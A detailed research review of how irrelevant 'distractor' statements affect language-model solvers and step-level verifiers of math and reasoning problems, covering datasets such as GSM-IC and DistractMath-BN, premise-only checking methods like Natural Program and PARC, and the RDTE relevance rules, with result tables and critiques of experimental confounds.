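Training on problems with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on distracting problems of familiar length, without lowering accuracy on clean ones. Training with only a few distractors also improved accuracy on distracting problems of familiar length, but lowered it on clean problems and on longer ones.

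Distractors also seem to cause arithmetic errors. On problems of familiar length with distractors, the solver trained without distractors found the right path 41.3% of the time but got every step right only 35.9% of the time, so about 13% of its correct paths contained a calculation error. For a solver trained on distractors, the figure was about 2%.

The search raised accuracy by 2.6 to 6.3 points on the longer problems and by 0.5 to 4.3 points on problems of familiar length. The reward model's input includes the full problem with its distractors, so these gains are some evidence that a verifier can rank steps usefully despite distractors. However, the experiment doesn't measure the score shift, and the gains may come partly from catching arithmetic errors. The search also uses more computation than the single attempt it is compared with.

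To label the reward model's training data, Yang, Huang and colleagues used the checking program to find the first mistake in each solution. They gave every piece before the mistake a positive label, and gave the mistake and everything after it a negative one. The program treats an unneeded quantity as a mistake, so the reward model learns to penalise irrelevance as well as invalidity.

At least some of the labels appear to be wrong. In one printed example, the goal is to find the number of cells in the "respiratory mucosa", a total that includes its pericytes. The program flags a count of muscle cells in the vocal cords as not required, and the labels turn negative at that point. But the problem defines the number of pericytes in terms of that count, so the count is required, and the solver calculated it correctly. The solver's actual error comes later, when it subtracts the wrong quantity,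 though this does not change the answer.

### Distractors that are harder to spot

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, criticise GSM-IC for using template sentences that solvers can learn to recognise. They instead have a language model write an extra condition about things already in the story, and use further prompts to reject conditions that are too easy or that change the solution. In one example, five friends split a restaurant bill, and the added condition is a $5 service fee on bills over $26. The bill comes to $25, so the fee doesn't apply, but a verifier would have to add up the bill to know this because the topic and wording don't reveal it.

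Another dataset, ProbleMathic, by Anantheswaran and colleagues, adds irrelevant numerical information to simple and complex problems. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) used it to test Llama 2 models with 16 worked examples in the prompt. On the complex problems, larger models kept to the intended solution better than smaller ones did, but size had no consistent effect on the simple problems.

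The lollipop problem belongs to DistractMath-BN, which Al Nazi and colleagues built from two sets of Bangla word problems, MGSM and MSVAMP. It has 3,685 problems with an average of 2.7 distractors each, in three varieties:

- numbers about the same kind of object but a different owner, such as the sister's lollipops
- other properties of the same object, such as how long a walk takes when the question is how far it goes
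- events that come to nothing, such as a friend who wanted to buy three dozen eggs but didn't.

GPT-4.1 and a native speaker checked that the distractors did not change the answers. Seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters attempted the problems. On MSVAMP, distractors lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 13.0% for Qwen 2.5 3B, from 72.3% to 48.7% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 81.1% to 66.9% for the reasoning model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also wrote about twice as much text per problem with distractors. Distractor numbers with a different owner caused the most errors.

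Al Nazi and colleagues then had the solver write its solutions as graphs instead of prose. Each number from the problem is a node labelled as a distractor or not, and a program calculates the answer from the nodes that the final result depends on. For the lollipop problem, a trained version of Gemma 3 12B correctly marked the sister's 18 as a distractor and got 14. On MSVAMP with distractors, a version trained with these labels scored 65.4%, while one trained on the same graphs without them scored 60.4%. On the original problems, the two did almost equally well, scoring 76.8% and 76.2%.

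This format helps a verifier because the solver labels each fact as relevant or irrelevant, and a wrong label is easier to find than a wrong assumption in a paragraph. The labels work much like the index numbers in relevance logic, which show the premises each line uses.

### Does attention to the distractor cause the error?

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) looked inside a solver to see why it fails. Their main experiment added random documents, random chat histories or "hard negatives" (text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it) to 11 existing test sets, most of which are not about maths. They report a drop in average score of up to 80%, for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but this figure depends heavily on the choice of average. They use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can lower sharply, and this model scored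 0.8% on one of the tool-use tests. With an ordinary mean, the same scores give a drop of about 45%.

The results on AIME 2025, a hard contest for secondary-school students, are the closest to the other experiments in this section. They are percentages of problems solved:

| Solver | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
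| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |

The contest has only 30 problems a year, so differences of a few points mean little. Even so, the two strongest solvers lost far less than Qwen3-4B-Thinking did.

To study the cause, Lee and colleagues measured attention, which determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. They tested one solver, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on simple arithmetic questions with irrelevant probabilities and weights added. Its attention to the distractor was much higher when its answer was wrong than when its answer was right.

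Attention to the distractor is correlated with the error but may not cause it. A solver that is already going to use the distractor's number has to attend to it in order to copy it. Some questions may also be confusing enough to cause both the attention and the error. Showing that attention causes the error would require changing the attention and seeing whether the answer changes.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, came closer to such a test. They first separated the effect of a distractor's meaning from the effects of its length and its numbers, by adding harmless clauses of matching length. Accuracy is in per cent:

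| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 85.9 |
| Harmless, no numbers | 94.1 | 85.6 |
| Harmless, same numbers as the distractor | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Distractor | 78.0 | 55.6 |

Extra length cost almost nothing. Extra numbers cost a few points, and most of the damage came from what the distractor meant.

In one experiment, researchers ran Llama on a problem it got wrong because of the distractor, but replaced its internal representation of the problem with the one from the harmless version. Making the swap at layers up to 22 of 80 fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 the swap had almost no effect. Other experiments suggest that the model chooses which operations to use (addition, subtraction or multiplication) between those layers, so the distractor apparently affects this choice rather than the arithmetic.

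Finally, they intervened on attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They identified 134 heads in these layers that, when attending to the distractor, made the solver less likely to start using it, and 163 that made it more likely. Doubling the output of the first group corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for randomly chosen heads from other layers. Doubling the output of the second group corrected 33%, although it should have made the results worse if only attention to the distractor mattered. Qu and Gomes warn that their measure does not establish which heads cause the failure, because doubling a head's output changes all of its effects, not only its response to the distractor. The warning applies even more to Lee and colleagues' analysis, which involved no intervention.

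### How easily newer solvers are distracted

On simple English problems, some solvers from 2025 hardly react to irrelevant sentences. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, added irrelevant but plausible sentences to 100 problems from GSM8K. The scores below are accuracies, weighted in the second column so that larger changes to the text count more:

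| Solver | Original problems | With irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.980 | 0.966 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.943 | 0.947 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.893 | 0.683 |
| phi4-mini | 0.723 | 0.729 |

A model can be weak at solving problems without being easily distracted, as Phi4-mini shows. Results also depend on the language and the distractors. *BanglaMATH* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on Bangla school problems with one to four distractors and concluded that neither was strongly robust.

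None of these experiments includes a leading model from late 2026. Code-davinci-002's failure rates are a poor guide to such models, and Golsefid's results suggest that a single irrelevant sentence in an English school problem is no longer a hard test. Those results don't show how the newest solvers handle distractors like the service fee, or long contexts full of related material.

### From solvers to verifiers

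The solvers' error rates don't apply to verifiers, which don't have to choose which facts to use. That could make distractors less harmful to verifiers, but a confidently written step might also lead a verifier to accept the use of a fact it would not have chosen itself.

GSM-IC's problems can also be used to test verifiers. A correct solution to an original problem stays correct after the irrelevant sentence is added, so a researcher could give a verifier the same solution with both versions of the problem and measure how much each step's score changes. Solutions from solvers misled by the irrelevant sentence would provide realistic invalid steps. Researchers can also add distractors to the solution itself. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) includes a prompt for writing sentences that are mathematically true and sound like part of the solution but don't advance it.

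On-topic distractors are probably the hardest for verifiers too, at least for prompted judges that see the whole problem, since these are often the same language models as the solvers. (Some later experiments hide the irrelevant text from the verifier.) Qwen 3 8B's reasoning about the lollipops is slight evidence of this. The model checked which lollipops were Jean's, as a good verifier would. It excluded 50 lollipops on sale in a shop, another distractor in the full problem, but counted her sister's 18 as hers.

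## Checking a step against everything before it or only against the premises it uses

If irrelevant statements distract a verifier, hiding them should make it more accurate. Two groups of researchers built methods on this idea, both citing the GSM-IC results on solvers. Each group compared full context with premise-only context, where the verifier sees only the premises that the step uses. Verifiers usually did better with premise-only context, but the two conditions differed in more than irrelevant text.

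### Steps that cite numbered premises

In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, whether whole solutions were correct. Across six sets of problems, it accepted 97% of valid solutions and 93% of faulty ones, even with two worked examples in the prompt. The researchers suspected that irrelevant premises caused the errors, since most of a solution is unrelated to any particular step.

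Their remedy is a format called Natural Program. The solver first writes the facts of the problem as a numbered list, and then writes its steps, each citing the smallest set of lines that it uses. The solver learns the format from an example in its prompt, which looks like this when shortened:

```
#1  Alice gets 5 apples.
#2  Apples cost $2 each, and she gets 50% off.
#3  She sells 2 of them for $1.
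#4  How much money was she out?
#5  (by #2)     Price per apple: 2 × 0.5 = $1
#6  (by #1 #5)  Cost of the apples: 5 × 1 = $5
#7  (by #3)     Money from the sale: $1
#8  (by #6 #7)  Money she is out: 5 − 1 = $4
```

To check line 8, the verifier gets lines 6, 7 and 8. With full context, it would also get lines 1 to 5, which are distractors for this step.

The verifier is again GPT-3.5-turbo. A worked example in its prompt divides verification into three checks. The grounding check tests whether each number in the step appears in the given information, and the other two cover the reasoning and the calculations. A step that fails any check gets a "no".

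### All premises or only the cited ones

Ling and colleagues ran the verifier on 50 valid and 50 faulty items from each set of problems. GSM8K, AQuA, MATH and AddSub contain maths problems. Date contains questions about calendar dates, and the Last Letters problems require giving the last letters of several words in a row. The table gives the percentage of items the verifier accepted, calculated from Ling and colleagues' accuracy figures, and the average of its accuracy on valid and faulty items.

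| Problems | Valid accepted, all premises | Valid accepted, cited only | Faulty accepted, all premises | Faulty accepted, cited only | Accuracy, all premises | Accuracy, cited only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64 | 84 | 44 | 16 | 60 | 84 |
| AQuA | 54 | 72 | 32 | 38 | 61 | 67 |
| MATH | 58 | 70 | 44 | 24 | 57 | 73 |
| AddSub | 95 | 95 | 76 | 60 | 60 | 68 |
| Date | 26 | 90 | 24 | 44 | 51 | 73 |
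| Last Letters | 96 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 51 | 51 |
| Average | 66 | 85 | 52 | 46 | 57 | 69 |

The extra premises shifted the verdicts in different directions on different datasets. On GSM8K and MATH, they made the verifier reject more valid items and accept more faulty ones. On AddSub, they only made it accept more faulty ones. On Date, the verifier rejected far more items of both kinds and accepted valid and faulty items at almost the same rate. Some of the smaller differences could be chance, since with 50 items a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about 7 points.

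The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable because the valid items were whole solutions and the faulty ones were single steps. Ling and colleagues count a solution as valid only if all its steps are valid. If the verifier had to accept each of four steps, the 84% and 64% for valid GSM8K solutions would correspond to about 96% and 89% per step, a much smaller difference.

The collapse on Date is more likely due to the wording of the reasoning check than to the amount of irrelevant text. The problems are very short, and one example in the prompts has only two numbered facts, one of which is the question. The check's stated purpose is to see whether the logic "correctly answers the question". A verifier given all the premises also receives the question, so it may reject a sound intermediate step, such as working out today's date, because the step doesn't answer it. Ling and colleagues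 don't test this explanation.

Hiding premises made no difference on Last Letters. Ling and colleagues point out that each step there depends on all the previous ones, so there is little to hide. Last Letters is of limited use as a control, however, because the verifier accepted about 95% of the faulty items in both conditions, so its accuracy on them was already too low to fall much.

### Other causes of the gain

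The worked example mattered at least as much as the choice of premises. Accuracy averaged 53% with only the cited premises and no example, compared with 57% with all premises and the example. On GSM8K, adding the example raised the share of faulty steps that the verifier caught from 26% to 84%. On Last Letters, it raised the share of valid items the verifier accepted from 12% to 96%, but also raised the share of faulty items it accepted from 20% to 94%. Ling and colleagues report no results for all premises without the example, so it's unclear whether hiding the uncited premises helps when there is no example.

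The correct result of the grounding check can also differ between the two conditions. In one GSM8K problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The solver correctly calculates 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, but cites only the statement about April. The step should fail the check if the verifier sees only that statement, which doesn't include the 0.81, but pass if it sees all the premises.

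Ling and colleagues count the wrong citation as an error that their method catches. Catching it is useful, just as it was useful to catch EntailmentBank steps that relied on facts they didn't cite. But a verifier that accepts this step with full context is checking it against everything before it rather than only the cited premises, so accepting it isn't a sign of distraction. If the 50 faulty steps include some like this one, part of the gain on faulty steps doesn't come from reducing distraction.

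The verifier had little effect on the solver's final answers. Ling and colleagues generated ten solutions per problem, discarded those that the verifier rejected, and chose the final answer by a vote among the rest. On the 8.4% of GSM8K problems where the vote was close, the verifier rejected 46.2% of the solutions with right answers, but only 40.6% of those with wrong answers and faulty reasoning. About three quarters of the rejected right-answer solutions contained faulty reasoning, so most of these rejections were correct, but they removed votes for the right answer.

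### Finding the premises afterwards

Natural Program works only if the solver writes in the required format. The method of Mukherjee and colleagues, called PARC (Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains), takes an ordinary solution and adds the premise links later. It has four stages:

1. For each step, a language model reads the question and the solution so far, and lists the earlier steps that the step directly relies on. The question counts as step 0.
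2. The model checks the step's calculations with nothing else in view.
3. The model checks whether the step follows from its premises, under instructions to assume that they are correct.
4. A program follows the premise links. If a step passed both checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program labels the step an *accumulation error*, meaning an error inherited from an earlier step.

The problem about Jean's lollipops, from the experiment with Bangla problems, shows what the labels mean. Only the first step, which counts her sister's lollipops as Jean's, contains a mistake of its own. The next two steps, which subtract the 2 she ate and divide by 2, follow from their premises but depend on the wrong total.

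A premise-only check can't detect inherited errors by itself, because it assumes the premises are correct. The links between steps and their premises make these errors detectable. They also allow a step that comes after a mistake to count as correct if it doesn't depend on the mistake. Datasets that mark only the first wrong step in a solution don't show which later steps depend on it.

PARC removes less from the verifier's input than Natural Program does. Its third stage omits only the unneeded earlier steps and always includes the whole question, with any irrelevant facts in it. The sister's 18 lollipops would therefore be in the input for every logic check.

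### How well language models find premises

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote solutions to problems from four collections, including GSM8K and MATH. The researchers sampled solutions with right and wrong final answers, and had GPT-4o plant errors in some of the right ones and adjust the later steps to match. PERL has 607 solutions, of which 203 have right answers, 214 have wrong answers and 190 have planted errors.

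OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. It marked 2,134 steps as correct, 764 as containing a mistake of their own and 741 as inheriting a mistake from an earlier step. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 71 items and disagreed with the premise labels in 4 cases and the error labels in 5. The disputed premise labels usually included an unnecessary step.

The next table compares these labels with the premises that other models listed. Precision is the percentage of a model's listed premises that are in the labels, and recall is the percentage of labelled premises that the model listed.

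| Model | GSM8K: precision | GSM8K: recall | MATH: precision | MATH: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 94.4 | 69.4 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3 | 97.6 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 89.3 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.4 | 63.5 | 55.9 | 59.7 |

The larger models missed few premises but often listed extra ones. On MATH, about 30% of the premises GPT-4o listed were not in the labels. A premise-only check that uses such lists still includes distractors, though fewer than a check that uses the full context.

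Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking the model about one earlier step at a time. On GSM8K solutions with correct answers, this raised GPT-4o's recall from 93.7% to 99.0% but lowered its precision from 89.4% to 75.3%. The models tended to include the premises of a premise. In Alice's problem, for example, line 8 uses the cost of the apples from line 6, and a model might also list the price per apple from line 5. The number of questions to the model grows with the square of the solution's length.

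### Full context and premise-only context in PARC

In the main experiment, each verifier labelled every step as correct, an error or an inherited error. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched o1-preview's. The last two columns cover only the solutions with correct final answers, where nearly all steps should be correct.

| Verifier and problems | All solutions, full context | All solutions, premise-only | Right answers, full context | Right answers, premise-only |
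|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 68.5 | 79.8 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 66.5 | 76.5 | 98.6 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 71.4 | 81.9 | 98.6 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MATH | 69.8 | 75.5 | 96.2 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 58.6 | 64.5 | 91.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 60.2 | 54.9 | 90.6 | 51.0 |

Overall accuracy rose in every row except the last. But accuracy on solutions with right answers usually fell, and it fell sharply for Llama 3.1 8B. A verifier that labels more steps as wrong will catch more errors even if it is no better at telling good steps from bad ones, which probably explains some of the gains.

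Poor premise finding doesn't explain the small model's drop on MATH. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave it the premises o1-preview had labelled, it still scored 56.5%, compared with 60.2% with full context.

The planted errors were easier to catch than natural ones. On GSM8K with premise-only context, GPT-4o labelled 86.7% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors and 65.2% in solutions with natural errors. A distractor test that uses only planted errors may therefore make a verifier look better than it is.

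### How much of the gain comes from hiding text

The two conditions used different prompts. With full context, the model got one prompt that described all the kinds of error, with instructions to mark a step as correct unless it found a specific mistake. With premise-only context, it got separate prompts for calculations and logic, so it had two chances to flag a step. The logic prompt also set a stricter standard, requiring that the step could be "directly inferred" from the premises. These differences alone could lead the model to flag more steps with premise-only context, both correctly and incorrectly.

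The treatment of inherited errors was even less equal. With full context, the verifier had to recognise them itself, although its instructions also told it to focus only on whether the current step was valid. A step that correctly subtracts 2 from a wrong total is valid in that sense. With premise-only context, the program applied the label by following the links. The effect shows up in the results for GSM8K solutions with wrong answers:

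| Kind of step | GPT-4o, full context | GPT-4o, premise-only | Llama 3.1 70B, full context | Llama 3.1 70B, premise-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8 | 94.2 | 96.8 | 88.8 |
| Contains its own mistake | 48.2 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 75.3 |
| Inherits a mistake | 13.2 | 44.9 | 12.0 | 57.5 |
| Average | 53.8 | 65.2 | 58.4 | 74.5 |

Inherited errors must make up about 30% of the total weight to produce these averages. They would then account for about 9 points of GPT-4o's 11-point gain and about 13.5 points of Llama's 16-point gain. Some of this may still be due to better checking, since the program can only trace a mistake that the verifier has found. But the same program could have been applied to the full-context verdicts, and Mukherjee and colleagues don't report that comparison.

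With the premise-only procedure, GPT-4o caught 7 points more of the steps with mistakes of their own and lost less than 2 points on correct steps. This is modest evidence that the procedure helped it tell the two apart. Llama caught 14 points more but lost 8 on correct steps. Even these changes could come from the prompts.

### Does an extra premise do any harm?

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that recall matters most in premise finding, because a missing premise can make a step impossible to verify while an extra one does no harm. This is logically correct, at least for deductive steps. But they hid the other steps on the grounds that irrelevant context leads language models into errors, which implies that extra premises can harm a verifier.

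The two positions are compatible if one or two extra premises are harmless but a long list of them is not. The paper's best evidence is its comparison of the labelled premises with those the verifier found, because the prompts and program are the same for both. On MATH, GPT-4o scored 76.8% with the labelled premises and 76.5% with its own, although its own lists included many extras and missed about a tenth of the needed premises. With its own lists, it scored slightly higher on GSM8K (79.8% against 78.7%) but lower on MetaMathQA, another of the four collections (79.4% against 82.9%).

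So a few extra premises seem to do little harm on most of these problems. The comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the lists differ in missing premises as well as extra ones.

Extra premises can also lead the program to mislabel a step even when they don't distract the verifier. Suppose a solution miscalculates the price of some pears, and a later step about apples doesn't use that price. If the model wrongly lists the pear step as a premise of the apple step, the program will label the apple step an inherited error, even if the verifier judged it correctly.

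### An experiment that would isolate distraction

To measure distraction alone, a researcher would have to keep the step, the prompt and the labels the same and change only the surrounding lines. Line 8 of Alice's problem, which subtracts the $1 sale from the $5 cost, could appear with these inputs:

| Lines shown with line 8 | Does line 8 follow? | What the input tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | yes | the starting point |
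| 1 to 7 | yes | the effect of five real distractors |
| 6 and 7, with repeats to match the length of lines 1 to 7 | yes | the effect of length alone |
| 7 | no | whether the verifier notices a missing premise |
| 2 to 5 and 7 | no | whether distractors hide the gap |

The last input leaves out line 1 as well as line 6. If line 1 were present, the verifier could multiply 5 apples by $1 to recover the missing cost, and the step would still follow. Tests that remove a derived premise from full context usually have this problem, because the lines it was derived from are still there.

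The test should also pair the same inputs with a faulty version of the step, such as 5 + 1 = 6. The verifier should judge only whether the step follows, with no label for inherited errors. All the earlier steps should be correct, so that none of them is a misleading premise. Adding the distractors one at a time would show whether they begin to matter at some point.

If distractors changed 10% of the verdicts on valid steps, with a net loss of 4 points in accuracy, a test with about 500 steps would have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% significance level. PERL already has more than four times that many correct steps with labelled premises, though people would need to check the labels for premises the steps don't use. The Natural Program experiment had only 50 valid items per set of problems, too few to detect an effect of this size.

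### Systems from 2026

Barkallah and colleagues built a system that rewrites a proof as modules and checks each module against its stated premises. They tested several reduced versions of it on *Hard2Verify*, with GPT-5.4 mini as the verifier. In one version, the model graded the whole rewritten proof in a single call. This version did better than a judge that read the original proof but worse than the full system, so part of the improvement comes from the rewriting, which makes premises explicit, and not from hiding the rest of the proof.

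Checking the modules separately improved results further, but it also gave the model many calls instead of one. Two other versions skipped the rewriting and graded each original step separately, one with the whole solution visible and the other with only that step visible. Both did worse than the full system. No version checked each rewritten module with the whole proof visible, which would separate the effect of hiding text from the effect of dividing up the work.

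One error that the full system caught shows how a narrow context can help. In a solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, an early result is that a set can't contain both a number d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The gap is fairly easy to see when the two statements are side by side.

On *Hard2Verify*, the full system and the ordinary judge both found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the full system raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. Barkallah and colleagues also tested it with GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs in which mathematicians had identified 24 errors. In a single run, the full system found 66% of the errors and the ordinary judge found 54%, a difference of only about three errors, with almost the same precision.

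Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, got a less favourable result. An agent built on OpenAI's Codex 5.4 expands each step of a proof and writes down the smallest set of statements that it needs, divided into those from the proof itself, those from outside sources and trivial background facts. Sun tested the agent on 21 research-level proofs, 11 of them valid, and compared it with a version that read the proof sentence by sentence without recording dependencies:

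| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof at once | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| With recorded premises | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The figures are averages over three runs. Recording the premises led the agent to reject one more flawed proof and one more valid one, so the total number of correct verdicts didn't change. That may be a good trade for a verifier meant mainly to catch errors, but a difference of one proof in each group is very weak evidence. The agent could also always see the whole proof, so the experiment tests whether writing down the premises helps, not whether hiding the others does.

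The valid proofs that the agent failed to accept suggest a drawback of strict premise lists. One treats a group as linear, an assumption that specialists leave unstated. The agent lacked this convention and would not add the assumption, but it accepted the proof when Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly with a simple instruction to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, though Sun suspects that its training included material about these problems.

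The system in *When the Chain Breaks* takes its premise-finding method from PARC. GPT-5 links each step to its premises and translates them all into formal logic. A logic solver then tests whether the step follows from those premises, and a separate tool checks factual claims against web pages. On 13 long solutions with 1,171 checkable sentences, the system found 80.1% of the errors, compared with 65.8% for GPT-5 with a plain prompt. Its precision was lower, at 30.6% compared with 43.2%.

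This design can be expected to have low precision, because the logic solver rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption, however obvious, and the fact checker flags a claim whenever its sources conflict or it finds no sources. The design introduced the solver, the fact checker and premise selection together, so the results don't show what premise selection contributed.

Instead of having distractors hidden from it, a verifier can be trained to handle them. The verifier in *SAFE*, a trained model with 8 billion parameters, sees all ten passages that come with a question, including the irrelevant ones. Its feedback raised the solvers' average accuracy from 76.7% to 85.6%. An early version made recurring mistakes, such as confusing people or things with similar names, as one would expect with on-topic distractors. Training on 848 more examples based on such failures raised the solvers'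 accuracy by 2.9 points.

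## Marking a step down for an irrelevant or redundant premise

Premise-only checks hide unneeded statements from the verifier because those statements may mislead it. Weir and colleagues instead treat an unneeded premise as a flaw in the step itself, so a good verifier should lower the step's score when it finds one. They took this view in RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), a dataset of about 1,000 human-rated steps. Other researchers label relevance separately and don't let it affect whether the reasoning counts as correct.

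### Three criteria from informal logic

Informal logic is the study of arguments as people make them in ordinary language. In 1977, Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed three criteria for a good argument, to replace deductive validity:

- *Relevance*: the truth of a premise makes a difference to the truth of the conclusion.
- *Acceptability*: a premise is worth believing, either because it is true or because the arguer and the audience both accept it.
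- *Sufficiency*: the premises together give enough grounds to make it reasonable to believe the conclusion.

How much is "enough" depends on the situation. Blair later added that sufficiency presupposes the other two criteria. Weir and colleagues cite this when they make the sufficiency score depend on relevance.

I don't think sufficiency depends on every premise being relevant. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that premises that don't bear on the conclusion can't be adequate grounds for it, while relevant premises can still fall short. That is true of the premises taken together, but one irrelevant premise doesn't make the others insufficient, as the mirror step with the added wall premise shows.

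Weir and colleagues also have a practical reason to penalise even one irrelevant or redundant premise. Their verifier filters steps for a system that must then prove every premise of each step that passes. An irrelevant premise gives the system an unnecessary proof to find, and a redundant one makes it prove the same thing twice.

### How an unneeded premise lowers the score

Annotators rated every premise from 1 to 5 for relevance and for redundancy, where 5 meant fully relevant or entirely new information. For science questions, they also rated whether each premise was true. They then rated the whole step from 1 to 5 for sufficiency, and a step passed if it scored 4 or 5.

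More than 30 rules connect the ratings. These are the ones that matter most for unneeded premises in the science questions:

| Flaw in the step | Sufficiency score | Can the step pass? |
|---|---|---|
| A premise has a relevance rating of 3 | at most 4 | yes |
| A premise has a relevance rating of 1 or 2 | at most 3 | no |
| Two premises entail the conclusion and a third is redundant | 4 | yes |
| Only one premise remains once the unneeded ones are gone | at most 3 | no |
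| Two different flaws, such as an irrelevant premise and missing information | at most 2 | no |

The rules treat irrelevance more harshly than redundancy. The worked examples in Weir and colleagues' prompt for GPT-4 show the difference. The conclusion is that the Moon and Earth are two objects:

| Premises | Sufficiency score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Earth is an object; the Moon is an object | 5 | yes |
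| The same two, and planets are objects | 4 | yes |
| The same two, and two objects can exert gravitational force on each other | 3 | no |

The conclusion follows in all three rows. The third row is a small distractor test, and its "correct" score falls by two points, to below the pass mark. This doesn't fit well with Weir and colleagues' own definition of the task, which is to judge whether proving the premises would be enough to prove the hypothesis. By that definition, the step in the third row should pass too.

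The examples don't always follow the rules, either. In another one, the step "the Earth has mass" comes after a premise that the Moon and Earth both have mass. The only flaw noted is the redundant third premise, which should mean a score of 4, but the step gets a 3.

### The Grand Canyon

In an example from the dataset itself, the conclusion is that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. All three premises got a 5 for truth and a 5 for redundancy. Their relevance ratings were:

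| Premise | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider | 5 |
| Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape | 5 |
| The Grand Canyon is a landscape | 3 |

A relevance rating of 3 means that removing the premise would make only a minimal difference. The step as a whole got a 2 for sufficiency. The annotators explained that the premises don't establish that erosion made the canyon wider, and that removing the third premise would not matter much. The step has two flaws, missing information and an unneeded premise, so its score is capped at 2.

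According to the explanation, the third premise is redundant, but its rating is a perfect 5 for redundancy and low for relevance. I think the explanation is right and the two ratings were swapped. "The Grand Canyon is a landscape" is relevant because it would help connect the canyon with the premise about erosion, but it is redundant because the first premise already mentions "the Grand Canyon's landscape". If the people who wrote the definitions can mix up relevance and redundancy, a verifier's ratings will probably have the same error.

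The step would fail here even without the unneeded premise, because the missing causal link would still cap its score at 3, or at 2 under another rule about effects with no direct link to their cause.

### A thousand steps from language models

ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote the steps while searching for proofs of answers to multiple-choice questions. Of these steps, 267 are for school science questions from the ARC collection and 775 are for questions from HotpotQA. Each step has two or three premises. The unneeded premises were proposed by a solver rather than planted as distractors.

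Irrelevant or redundant premises were common. In 49% of the steps, at least one premise had a relevance rating of 3 or lower, and in 36% at least one was redundant. Only 27% of the steps passed. The low pass rate is partly due to the choice of conclusions, since some steps argue for a wrong answer. The 49% includes steps with premises like the one about the Grand Canyon, which the annotators considered slightly relevant.

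Two people rated each step. Before they discussed their differences, they agreed 79% of the time, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier datasets whose annotators had only brief instructions. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53, compared with 0.34 and 0.31 in the earlier datasets.

The detailed rules probably helped the annotators agree, but the annotators were four of the researchers, who had developed the rules together while working through examples. Agreement also doesn't show that a rule is right, only that people can apply it consistently, since annotators told to fail every step with three premises would agree almost perfectly.

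### Scores under two sets of labels

Weir and colleagues tested verifiers on whether a step passes, using the F₀.₅ score:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R).

P is precision, the share of accepted steps that deserved to pass, and R is recall, the share of deserving steps that the verifier accepted. The formula gives more weight to precision because accepting a bad step can send the search down a useless branch. A verifier that accepted every step would score about 32 out of 100 if 27% of steps deserve to pass.

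The table includes results on BaRDa, a collection of steps with especially high annotator agreement, taken from the two earlier datasets. Its labels come from people who judged only whether the reasoning went wrong.

| Verifier | RDTE, science | RDTE, HotpotQA | BaRDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, RDTE rules and examples | 59 | 53 | 76 |
| GPT-4, RDTE rules only | 58 | 49 | 66 |
| GPT-4, BaRDa's prompt | 44 | 48 | 83 |
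| ChatGPT, RDTE rules and examples | 36 | 35 | 72 |
| Entailer, 11 billion parameters | 48 | 38 | 77 |
| RoBERTa filter from an older tree-building system | 37 | 36 | 72 |
| General inference classifier | 45 | 44 | 79 |
| ChatGPT trained on GPT-4's ratings | 48 | 51 | 75 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-4's ratings | 66 | 56 | 72 |

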